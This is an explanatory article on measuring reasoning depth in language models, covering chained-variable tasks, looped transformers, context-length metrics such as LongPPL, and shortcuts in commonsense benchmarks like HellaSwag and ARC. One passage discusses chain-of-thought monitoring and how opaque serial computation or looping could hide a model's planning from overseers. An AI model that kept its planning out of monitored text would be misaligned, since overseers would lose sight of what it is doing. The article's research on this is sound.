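# Testing reasoning depth in language models: long chains, planning and multi-hop retrieval compared with short-context commonsense tests

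## What is reasoning depth?

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in a task that have to be done one after another because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose someone has a box of birth certificates and wants to find out where Anna's maternal grandmother was born. They find the mother's name on Anna's certificate, then the grandmother's name on the mother's certificate, and then the birthplace on the grandmother's certificate. This task has a depth of three, while reading a phone number off a business card has a depth of one.

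Researchers try to measure how deep a task a language model can manage. This is difficult because a model can fail a deep task for reasons unrelated to depth, such as the text being too long or the model running out of room to write. It can also pass a deep task without working through its steps.

### How a language model gets to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Whatever the model retains from its training text is stored in these parameters. Developers train the model by next-token prediction. The model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

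Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts. It is the exponential of the average next-token loss on a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that occurred. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Because perplexity averages over every token, the few that require reasoning have little effect on it.

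Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates these lists, partly by moving information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one next token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again.

Chains of thought and looped transformers both matter for reasoning depth. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts, so it does more computation per token with no extra parameters.

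### One link, then four

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, give a tiny example of a task with some depth:

`a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?`

The question is about d. The text gives no number for d, only a link to b, and b is 2, so answering requires following one link. The assignments a=1 and c=a aren't needed.

Now lengthen the chain:

`a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, e=d, f=e, g=f, g=?`

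The route runs from g to f, to e, to d, to b, and then to 2, which makes four links. Next, leave the chain alone and scatter irrelevant assignments through it:

`a=1, b=2, h=7, c=a, d=b, i=h, e=d, j=c, k=5, f=e, m=j, g=f, n=k, g=?`

This looks harder but is as deep as before, because the route from g to 2 still has four links. The depth depends only on the question, so the same text can also supply an easy item, such as asking for the value of k, which the text states directly.

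| Version | Assignments in the text | Links to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Original, asking for d | 4 | 1 |
| Lengthened, asking for g | 7 | 4 |
| Padded, asking for g | 13 | 4 |
| Padded, asking for k | 13 | 0 |

The padding makes a lucky guess less likely. The seven-assignment version contains two numbers, so a model that picks one at random without following the chain is right half the time. The padded version contains four, so the same strategy is right a quarter of the time.

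Papers start counting depth at different points. Saunshi and colleagues call the original example depth 1, because it has one link. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, count every assignment on the way to the number, including b=2, so the same example has depth 2 on their scale. Comparing "depth 4" across papers therefore requires checking where each one starts counting.

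Depth is a property of a particular derivation, and the same answer can have a shallower one. In the four-link chain, one could combine g=f and f=e into g=e while also combining e=d and d=b into e=b, then join the results to get g=b. This takes two rounds of work instead of four, so showing that a task forces a model to work in sequence requires a separate argument.

### Three things that look like depth

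A question can be hard without being deep, though people often confuse the two. It can be hard because the input is long, because it requires many facts side by side (breadth), or because it calls for knowledge that only the model's parameters can supply. It is easy to construct a task that is hard almost entirely for any one of these reasons.

To test length, one could hide the sentence "The locker code is 4471" in a 300-page novel and ask for the code. The model has to take in a lot of text, but it needs only one fact and no chain. To test breadth, one could list the ages of twelve people and ask who is oldest. The text is short, and no age depends on any other. The one-line question "In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?" tests knowledge, because the model either has the date stored or does not. The four-link chain differs from all three because it is only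 seven tiny assignments, the prompt contains all the information needed, and the only difficulty is the order of the steps.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, distinguish precisely between depth and breadth. They draw the derivation of an answer as a graph, with an arrow from each operation to whatever depends on it, and define depth as the number of operations on the longest path. For example, finding out which film came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, takes two separate lookups of release dates at depth one and a comparison at depth two. More lookups of the same kind would not increase the depth. Test designers can vary depth and breadth separately. *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?* (2024) describes a variable-tracking task that gets harder with more hops in a chain or with more chains, though only extra hops make it deeper.

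Length is harder to separate from depth, because deeper problems usually take more words to state. The chain above grew from four assignments to seven when it went from one link to four. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) had the same problem on a larger scale in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. They gave models small programs of facts and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and asked whether a statement followed. Depth and input length were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), and in their first statistical analysis, length accounted for nearly all of the decline in accuracy.

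So they built a second set, with questions of different depths about the same programs, all around 2,600 tokens long. With length fixed, the average accuracy of four open models fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10, where guessing gives 50%. Length also lowered accuracy, since the same models scored 99% on depth-0 questions when the program was only 133 tokens long. The original test could not have separated the effects of depth and length.

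Depth is harder to separate from length in ordinary documents, because nobody knows the true depth of a question about a financial report. Qin and colleagues had two language models reconstruct the reasoning behind 6,550 questions, and the two agreed on the depth in 65.6% of cases. Even with this noisy measure, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of depth within a task was associated with a score 1.6 percentage points lower, about the same as the 1.7 points for input length. Both associations are small and may not be causal, but noise in the depth estimates is more likely to have weakened the association with depth than to have created it.

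### Where the steps can happen

A model that gets the four-link chain right has done the work somewhere. There are four places to look.

A model can carry out reasoning steps across its layers within a single forward pass. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs of variable assignments, with irrelevant chains mixed in, until it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then replaced parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from a run with a different starting number, and checked which replacements changed the answer. The number moved along the chain of assignments as it passed through successive layers. Components in layers 6 and 7 handled the first hop, components in layers 7 to 9 handled the second and third, and layer 11 delivered the result. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry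 out this way in one pass.

The same experiment shows a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer that skips the steps. Partway through training, the model reached 56% accuracy, mostly by answering with whatever number appeared in the first line or two, because long chains tended to start there. Training never fully removed this shortcut, and the final model's method for following chains built on it.

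A model can also carry out steps by looping, which means passing its input through the same layers more than once. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report from the Nanbeige LLM Lab, describes a released model that goes through its stack of layers twice. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, counts 22 layers in that stack, so the effective depth, the number of layer applications in a forward pass, is 44. This number does not convert neatly into reasoning depth, which is a property of the task rather than the model. Applying 22 layers twice is also not the same as having 44 different layers, as *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) points out. Still, looping can help a model follow longer chains. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses puzzles in which Omar is honest, Bert says Omar is honest, Ben calls Bert a liar, and the model has to work out whether Ben tells the truth. On chains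 longer than any in training, the looped model was right 72.6% of the time, while a single-pass model with three times the parameters performed at chance.

The third place is the text that the model writes. For the four-link chain, it can write "g is f, f is e" and so on, so that each forward pass only has to find the next link and later passes can read the result. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that this matters so much for a standard transformer because information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and can return to the start only through written tokens. They also calculate that in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the longest unbroken sequence of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, between one token and the next is at most 4,490. Only 120 of those come from the length of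 the input, even at the maximum length, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but almost no sequential steps.

Finally, steps can happen across tool calls, when a model runs a program or a search and reads the result. Sometimes the tool does the hard part. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024), using a calculator raised one two-billion-parameter model's score on math word problems from 15.4% to 27.1%. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest of Al-Negheimish and colleagues' problems in half a second, so a model with access to one would only need to paste in the program. In other tasks, the tool supplies results but the model still has to connect the steps itself. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that edit and run software over many turns, on jobs with up to eight repairs that depend on each other. With prompts of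 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the average score dropped by 58.4 points between one repair and eight.

A score on the four-link chain could therefore come from layers, loops, a written scratchpad or a Python script, which involve very different abilities. Anyone who publishes the score has to state which of these the test allowed, and how much of each. In the Prolog experiments, for example, the Qwen3.5 models often hit the limit on output tokens before they reached an answer. Those failures partly reflect the token limit, and it isn't clear how much they reflect reasoning depth.

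### Who needs to know

Model designers need to measure reasoning depth to choose between architectures. They can use a fixed budget for more distinct layers, more loops through the same layers, or longer written reasoning. The best choice may depend on whether the intended work requires deep reasoning or mostly stored knowledge. In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) warn that different metrics can favor different designs even under the same experimental controls.

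Safety researchers have another reason, which is that developers monitor chains of thought to catch a model planning something it should not, and this works only if the important steps appear in the text. The question became public in September 2026, when news that OpenAI had used looping in its Astra model alarmed several safety experts (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

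Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want developers to report such figures routinely. They propose counting the longest run of computation that does not pass through text, which developers can calculate from a model's design before training. The count treats a chain of thought as text even if training has made it unreadable. It describes how much sequential computation an architecture can do at most without writing anything down. Measuring how much of that capacity a trained model uses requires giving it chains like the one from g to 2, forbidding it to write anything down, and seeing how many links it can follow.

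## How much context does next-word prediction need?

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from the words just before them. For example, a model can predict the word after "the United States of" without any earlier text. Few tokens depend on much earlier text, and perplexity is computed from the average loss over all tokens, so a model can get much better at predicting those few while its perplexity barely changes.

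Loss on a single token, the −log p in the perplexity formula, is measured in nats. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2 nats, and 2 of those tokens are names that otherwise appear only in the opening chapter. The model's loss on each name is 6 nats, a probability of about 0.25% for the right name. A redesigned model then learns to find the names, and its loss on each falls to 1 nat, a probability of about 37%. The total loss falls by 10 nats, so the mean falls by 0.01 and perplexity falls from 7.39 to 7.32.

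Another redesign could reach a perplexity of 7.32 without using the opening chapter. It would only have to raise the probability of every token by about 1%, for example from 20% to 20.2%. Someone who sees only the perplexities can't tell these two models apart.

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved that a predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens can come within I/ℓ nats of the best possible predictor, on average. I is the mutual information between past and future, meaning how much the past reveals about everything still to come. If I were 50 nats, limiting the window to 1,000 tokens would add at most 0.05 nats per token to the average error. Roughly, when a short-window predictor gives the actual next token far too low a probability, that token carries information about the distant past, and it is now inside the window. Such a predictor may still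 be hard to build, because the data needed to learn it by counting grows exponentially with the window. Sharan and colleagues concluded that average error is a poor metric when the aim is to capture long-range dependencies.

### The shortest context that works

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how many tokens in real text need distant context by hiding the earlier text and revealing it a little at a time. It defines a token's minimal context length as the smallest number of immediately preceding tokens with which a model predicts it correctly and confidently. A prediction is correct if the model's top guess is the token that actually came next, and confident if that guess beats the runner-up by at least 0.2 in probability.

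The researchers used three open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, as predictors. The texts came from six datasets. Reddit stories, CNN/DailyMail news and Wikipedia articles supplied the short documents, cut to 1,000 tokens, while US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters supplied passages of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The researchers took 100 documents from each dataset and sampled 100 positions in each document. At each position, they tried the last 32 tokens first, then widened the window by 16 tokens at a time for short documents and 64 for long ones.

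For 75–80% of the sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough to predict the next word. In the long documents, 96 tokens was only the second window size tested. The pattern held in eight languages and in code, mathematics and medical text. It also held for both whole words and word fragments, so it isn't a side effect of models completing half-written words.

The main weakness is how tokens are selected. A token counts only if the model, given the full text, predicts it correctly and confidently. If predicting a name requires recalling it from chapter one, and an 8-billion-parameter model fails to do so, the name is left out. A stronger model might recall it, which would add a long-context token to the count. The 75–80% is therefore a share of the confident, correct predictions of fairly small models, not of all tokens in English.

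The definition also depends only on the top guess. Suppose the correct next word is "kitchen", and the last 32 tokens are enough to make it the top guess at 50%, with nothing else above 10%. The rest of the novel raises it to 80%. The minimal context length is still 32, even though the distant text lowers the loss on "kitchen" by 0.47 nats, an improvement that perplexity does reflect.

Vakilian and colleagues built a variant that catches such cases. It asks for the shortest context that brings the model's whole distribution over next tokens close to the one it produces with the full text, using a standard distance between distributions (the Jensen–Shannon distance). This variant needs no knowledge of the true next token. For LLaMA-3 it gives a much less local picture:

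| Text | Window (tokens) | Enough for the right top guess | Enough for a similar distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 | 75.19% | 36.36% |
| News | 64 | 80.52% | 45.43% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 78.15% | 31.65% |

With a looser distance threshold (0.2), most tokens still needed only a short context, though the skew was weaker than before. With a stricter one (0.1), the distribution flattened and sometimes became U-shaped, so that tokens tended to need either very little of the text or nearly all of it. The U shape came mostly from the shorter sequences. Distant text therefore often changes the predicted probabilities but seldom changes which token is most likely.

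*Learning When to Attend* (2026) describes a layer in which every token attends to nearby text, but only tokens chosen by a learned router attend to the full text. Some evidence also suggests that models rely too heavily on nearby words. When Vakilian and colleagues boosted the probability of tokens that the full text made more likely, LLaMA-2-7B's F1 score (which measures word overlap with the right answer) on questions about stories rose from 16.1 to 24.1.

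### How far back models have looked

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. Giving it more than about 200 tokens of context hardly improved its predictions. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back also made almost no difference, but replacing them with unrelated words did, because the network kept a rough sense of the distant text's topic but not its word order.

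Transformers can use more context than earlier language models. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which could take in 8,192 tokens, on old books. Its perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context. Predictions kept improving for a few kinds of token, especially words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V". Changing the heading "Chapter IV", 2,300 tokens earlier, to "Chapter V" raised the loss on that token by more than 10 nats. The average over the whole text barely reflected this increase.

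They also compared the Routing Transformer with a simpler version that attended only to nearby tokens at each layer. The Routing Transformer had lower perplexity, but the gap was about the same with short and long prefixes. Much of its advantage therefore came from better prediction of local text, and the lower perplexity was weak evidence that its long-range attention worked.

Distant text still carries some information. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the average loss of newer models on web text was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens, though the loss on poetry seemed to level off. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, isolated the effect of word order by comparing intact context with the same words scrambled. Across ten collections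 of text and speech, the effect of a token's place in the sequence was roughly inversely proportional to its distance. A token 500 places back therefore counts for about a tenth as much as one 50 places back, but the stretch from 100 to 1,000 tokens back has ten times as many tokens as the stretch from 10 to 100, so the two stretches contribute about the same in total.

These results are more consistent with short-context dominance than they first appear, because many weak influences can together lower average loss measurably while almost none of them changes the model's top guess.

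### Perplexity on the tokens that need distant text

If averaging over all tokens hides the important ones, one remedy is to average over only the important ones. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with a retrieval test in which a model has to find the line with a given label in a long list and repeat its number. Most of the expected answer is stock phrasing copied from the question. Perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the stock phrasing was almost unrelated to accuracy.

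Ordinary text doesn't come with marked answers, so they had a strong reference model predict each token twice, once with the full text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets both of these conditions:

- log p(token | full text) − log p(token | last 4,096 tokens) > 2
- log p(token | full text) > −2

The first condition means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second means that the reference model gives the token a probability above about 13.5% when it has the full context, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict however much text comes before them. On the retrieval test, using both scores together identified the answer tokens with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the first score alone. Long-context perplexity, or LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens only.

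Fang and colleagues calculated perplexity on 50 government reports and compared it with scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a perfect measure would have a correlation of −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

On two of the three benchmarks, lower ordinary perplexity went with slightly worse scores. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports the related result that LLaMA2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for long text.

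Fang and colleagues also gave extra weight during training to tokens that gain from long context. After 100 steps, this raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on LongEval from 24% to 46% in the best case, but made no difference with other training data. The correlations are strong, but they depend on a good reference model, and LongPPL no longer distinguished between models when each model was used to select its own key tokens. The choice of benchmarks also favors a strong correlation, because LongEval and much of RULER test retrieval, which is close to what the key tokens capture.

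"Long" also means something different for LongPPL than for Vakilian and colleagues. A token that depends on a sentence 500 tokens back counts as long-context in their study but would never be a key token for LongPPL.

### What later work adds

Averaging may not be the only problem. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) accepts that explanation but argues that perplexity also tends to favor less confident predictors, especially on long inputs. Choosing better tokens would not fix that.

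Some evidence also supports ordinary perplexity as a measure of long-context ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes experiments by Lu and colleagues, who extended the context window of one base model, LLaMA2-7B, by several methods. Among those versions, ordinary perplexity on government reports correlated with long-context scores.

Ordinary perplexity predicted long-context performance much less well when the architecture changed. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, varying four design choices that look minor, such as whether some layers see only the last 4,096 tokens. After identical long-context training, scores on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of the first training stage accounted for 29% of the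 variation in those scores, and loss during the long-context stage for only 6%. LongPPL tracked the benchmarks closely. A plausible reading is that ordinary perplexity can rank variants of one model but is unreliable for ranking architectures, though the two studies measured loss on different texts.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, have since fitted a formula that predicts LongPPL from model size and the amounts of short- and long-context training. Fitted on models of up to 245 million parameters, not counting embeddings, it predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for an 821-million-parameter model with an average error below 2%. Ordinary perplexity could easily miss an improvement in LongPPL because it averages over all tokens, and Fang and colleagues found that distant text strongly influenced fewer than 10% of the tokens in government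 reports. If 1% of a text's tokens were key tokens, an improvement of one nat on each would lower the average loss by only 0.01 nats.

LongPPL can be noisy when a document has very few key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which uses LongPPL to compare designs, excludes documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their estimates were occasionally enormous.

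### Little context, many steps

All of this work measures how far back a model has to look. How many steps it has to take once it has looked is a separate matter. The locker code hidden in a 300-page novel needs a great deal of context and one lookup. For the opposite case, ask a model for only the last digit of this sum:

`7+8+6+9+5+4+8+7+3+6`

The answer is 3, and everything needed to find it fits within 32 tokens, the smallest window that Vakilian and colleagues tried. Working from left to right takes nine additions, each of which depends on the previous result. Adding in pairs reduces this to four rounds, which is still more sequential steps than finding the locker code takes.

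Vakilian and colleagues measured minimal context length on a reasoning model's chains of thought, which contain many steps. Short context was enough slightly more often than in other text. This may be because each result is written down shortly before the next step uses it. But it could also be because reasoning models write a lot of predictable filler. Minimal context length can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't count steps.

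LongPPL doesn't count them either. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it, with much shorter windows, as a way to predict which styles of written reasoning work best, and it did worse than ordinary perplexity (correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82). Some looped models predict text worse than ordinary models but score higher on reasoning, and LongPPL would not necessarily show why. With its usual window, it would leave out the last digit of the sum, because cutting the text to its last 4,096 tokens removes nothing that the sum needs.

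## What do commonsense multiple-choice tests measure?

Papers that compare small and mid-sized language models usually report perplexity alongside scores on a handful of multiple-choice tests, often under the heading "reasoning". Most of the questions fit in a few lines, and people find them easy. A high score is weak evidence of reasoning depth, because on some tests a model can often pick the right option without seeing the question, and on others it needs the question but only one or two steps to answer it. Very small models score about as well as guessing would, so their scores reveal little about any ability.

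### The usual tests

| Test | Task | Options |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose how a short description of an activity continues | 4 |
| PIQA | Choose the better of two ways to do something physical | 2 |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two people or things a sentence refers to | 2 |
| ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge | Answer school science questions | Usually 4 |
| OpenBookQA | Answer elementary science questions | 4 |
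| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | None |

Papers often list LAMBADA with these tests, although it isn't multiple choice. Its designers chose passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. It therefore needs more context than most next-word prediction, though still only a few sentences.

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical HellaSwag item, in which a woman walks up to a barbell, bends down and takes hold of it. The right ending is that she "stands and lifts the weight over her head". In one wrong ending she pulls the barbell forward, and in another she pulls a rope attached to it. The third wrong ending, "swings and lands in her arms", makes little sense after any opening.

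*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two ARC tests, which together contain 7,787 questions from science exams for children aged about 8 to 13. An ARC-Easy question is "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", and the options are speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. An ARC-Challenge question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", where the answer is luster and the wrong options are mass, weight and hardness.

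WinoGrande grew out of an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, gives a pair of sentences from that older test. In both, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one sentence and repaired in the other. The model has to work out that "it" is the tree in the first and the roof in the second.

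### How a model chooses an option

Small models often can't follow an instruction such as "answer with a letter", so researchers usually use log-likelihood scoring, which doesn't require the model to write anything:

1. Join the question and one of the options into a single text.
2. Run the model over the text and record the probability it gave to each token of the option.
3. Add up the logarithms of those probabilities.
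4. Do the same for every other option, and take the one with the highest total as the model's answer.

In symbols, the score of an option is

score = Σ log p(token i | question, earlier tokens of the option)

Every token adds a negative number to the total, so long options tend to lose. The usual correction is length normalization, which divides the total by the option's length in either tokens or bytes. The choice of divisor can change the answer, as in this example with invented numbers:

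| | Tokens | Bytes | Total | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 4 | 28 | −8 | −2.00 | −0.29 |
| Option B | 8 | 32 | −12 | −1.50 | −0.38 |

Option A has the better total score and the better score per byte, but option B has the better score per token, even though the model's predictions are the same in each case. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025, revised 2026), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues found that on HellaSwag, total scores favored short endings, while per-token and per-byte scores favored long ones because later tokens in a text are easier to predict than the first few.

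Log-likelihood scoring evaluates each option separately and leaves no room for a chain of thought, so any reasoning has to happen inside the network. This would suit a test of latent reasoning, meaning multi-step computation that the model doesn't write out, if the questions needed several steps.

Larger models can take the test by reading all the options and writing the number of the best one. Chizhov and colleagues compared this method with log-likelihood scoring on HellaSwag. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 84% by log-likelihood and 92% by writing its answer, while OLMo 2 32B scored 87% and 86%. Which model ranked higher therefore depended on the method.

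### Answering HellaSwag without the question

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), cited by Chizhov and colleagues, warns that tests with low construct validity can misdirect research. HellaSwag is supposed to measure commonsense reasoning, which should mean working out what follows from the situation in the question.

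The way HellaSwag was built makes it doubtful that the test measures common sense. The right endings came from video descriptions and articles on the how-to site WikiHow. The wrong ones came from the original GPT, a 2018 model that wrote much worse than current ones. HellaSwag's designers kept the machine-written endings that models of the time scored as most plausible but that people found nonsensical.

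Chizhov and colleagues audited all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. They removed the question and had ten models choose from the endings alone. On average, 68% of the predictions stayed the same. When they replaced the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, the average was about 65%.

The 68% counts every unchanged answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy fell. Llama 3.2 1B kept 69% of its answers, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. Seeing the question therefore added 15 percentage points to this model's accuracy, and the endings alone put it 22 points above guessing. The 68% is also an average over a wide range. OLMo 2 32B kept only half of its answers when it wrote them out, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 50%.

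A model may use the question and still pick the ending it would have picked without it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the question. But items with unchanged answers can't show whether a model used the question, and all ten models got the same 18% of items right without seeing it. Memorized answers are unlikely to be the main explanation, since the models also repeated many of their wrong answers.

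One likely reason is that many wrong endings are implausible whatever the question. The audit used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to label every item, and the model marked 85.1% of items as having at least one such ending. In one of these items, a car owner can choose between "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats.

The 85.1% is much less certain than the results of removing the question. Two people labeled 100 of the same items, and they agreed with each other on this criterion only 40% of the time. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79% of items and with the other on 47%. At least one wrong ending had a language error in 68.6% of items, compared with 24.1% for the right ending, but each item has three wrong endings and only one right one. If every ending had the same 24.1% chance of an error, independently of the others, about 56% of items would have an error in at least one wrong ending.

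Llama 3.2 1B also did better when the right ending was the longest, answering 72% of those items correctly and 59% of the others. A preference for long endings can help a model answer some items without the question, but it hurts on others, because the audit found that the right ending is the longest in only 23% of items, slightly less often than chance would predict. The preference probably makes the score noisier more than it raises it.

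Li and colleagues instead changed the question so that a different answer became correct. They rewrote HellaSwag items and a similar Chinese set in seven ways and tested 41 models. On the English items, Qwen2.5-72B scored 72% on the originals and averaged 48% on the rewritten versions, while people scored about 96% on both. The hardest change was negation. The question about the barbell now ends with what the woman will *not* do, so "swings and lands in her arms" becomes the right answer and a sensible ending becomes wrong. Average accuracy on the negated items was 9%, far below what guessing would give.

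A score that low suggests the models kept choosing the familiar ending. The scoring method may also partly explain the result. Few people would write that a woman will not swing and land in her own arms, so a good predictor of text should assign that sentence a low probability even though it is true. Where models answered by log-likelihood, the negated items partly tested whether the true sentence was also likely to be written.

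### PIQA and WinoGrande

Chizhov and colleagues ran the same check on two other tests, using Gemma 3 12B. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test | Guessing | With question | Question removed | Filler instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 52.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 |

PIQA has the same problem as HellaSwag. The model beat guessing by 36 points with the task shown and by 27 points with it removed. This may be because a description of a silly way to do something often sounds silly even to a reader who doesn't know the task. Global PIQA, a manually corrected version of the test, had fewer language errors, but the model still scored 79.7% on its English questions with the task removed.

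WinoGrande is the only one of the three tests on which accuracy fell to chance. This is less reassuring than it looks, because WinoGrande's options are single words, which leave almost nothing to choose by once the sentence is removed.

The known shortcut in the older Winograd test was an association between words in the sentence. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can link "repaired" to "roof" without understanding what happened in the storm. As Ananya reports, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of Winograd sentences in 2021, and it still got at least 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. WinoGrande's designers used an algorithm to filter out sentences with such associations. We can't tell how well that filter worked by removing the whole sentence, because that also removes any associations the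 filter missed.

### How many steps the questions take

A model that needs the question to find the answer may still not need many steps. For the fallen tree, it has to know that people get fallen trees removed and damaged roofs repaired, and match one of these facts to the sentence. The barbell item takes about as much reasoning. Considering four endings instead of one adds breadth but hardly any depth, because the model can judge each ending separately. Elazar told Ananya that the Winograd test and WinoGrande, though described as tests of common sense, only test pronoun identification.

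ARC-Challenge is more plausibly a test of depth, and some papers use it to test multi-hop reasoning, in which a model looks up one fact and uses it to find the next. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) does this to compare a standard transformer with one that has modified attention. The standard model scored 24.66% and the modified one 26.11%, which the paper describes as a clear advantage in multi-hop reasoning. Those scores correspond to 289 and 306 right answers out of 1,172, and guessing would get about 293. The gap between the models is also smaller than the test's margin of error, which Clark and colleagues put at 2.5 points either way.

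A larger gap wouldn't settle the matter either, because of how Clark and colleagues chose the questions. They ran two simple programs on every question and put it in ARC-Challenge if both got it wrong. One program searched a 50-billion-token collection of web text for a sentence that resembled the question joined to an option. The other measured how strongly the words of the question and the option go together, using pointwise mutual information:

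PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that two words or phrases occur within ten words of each other, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. "Barometer" and "pressure" have a high PMI, so the barometer question went into ARC-Easy. The luster question went into ARC-Challenge because no web sentence closely matched it and because "mineral" tends to occur near "hardness", a wrong option.

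This procedure selects questions that are hard for a search engine and a word counter. A question can be hard for both because it takes several steps, but also because the fact is worded differently on the web or because a wrong option shares vocabulary with the question. In a sample of 100 Challenge questions, Clark and colleagues listed multi-hop reasoning as one of nine types of reasoning.

Some of the questions appear to need two steps. In one question about what will trigger an animal's fight-or-flight response, the answer is competition for food. Clark and colleagues found few sentences in their collection of science text that connect the two directly, but it did contain sentences describing competition as a threat and others describing threats as triggers for the response, which a model could chain together.

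It is hard to say how common multi-hop questions are in ARC-Challenge. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) had at least three people label each of 192 Challenge questions with the kind of reasoning it needed. At least one person chose multi-hop as the main kind on 45 questions, a majority did on 6, and everyone did on none. These counts are probably too low, because the instructions gave most other labels precedence over multi-hop. But overall agreement on the kind of reasoning was no better than chance, so the labels can't support a claim that ARC-Challenge is mainly multi-hop.

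Boratko and colleagues also defined multi-hop questions loosely, as those that need two or more pieces of evidence, whether or not one piece depends on the other. A question that needs two facts a model can look up independently meets this definition but adds no reasoning depth.

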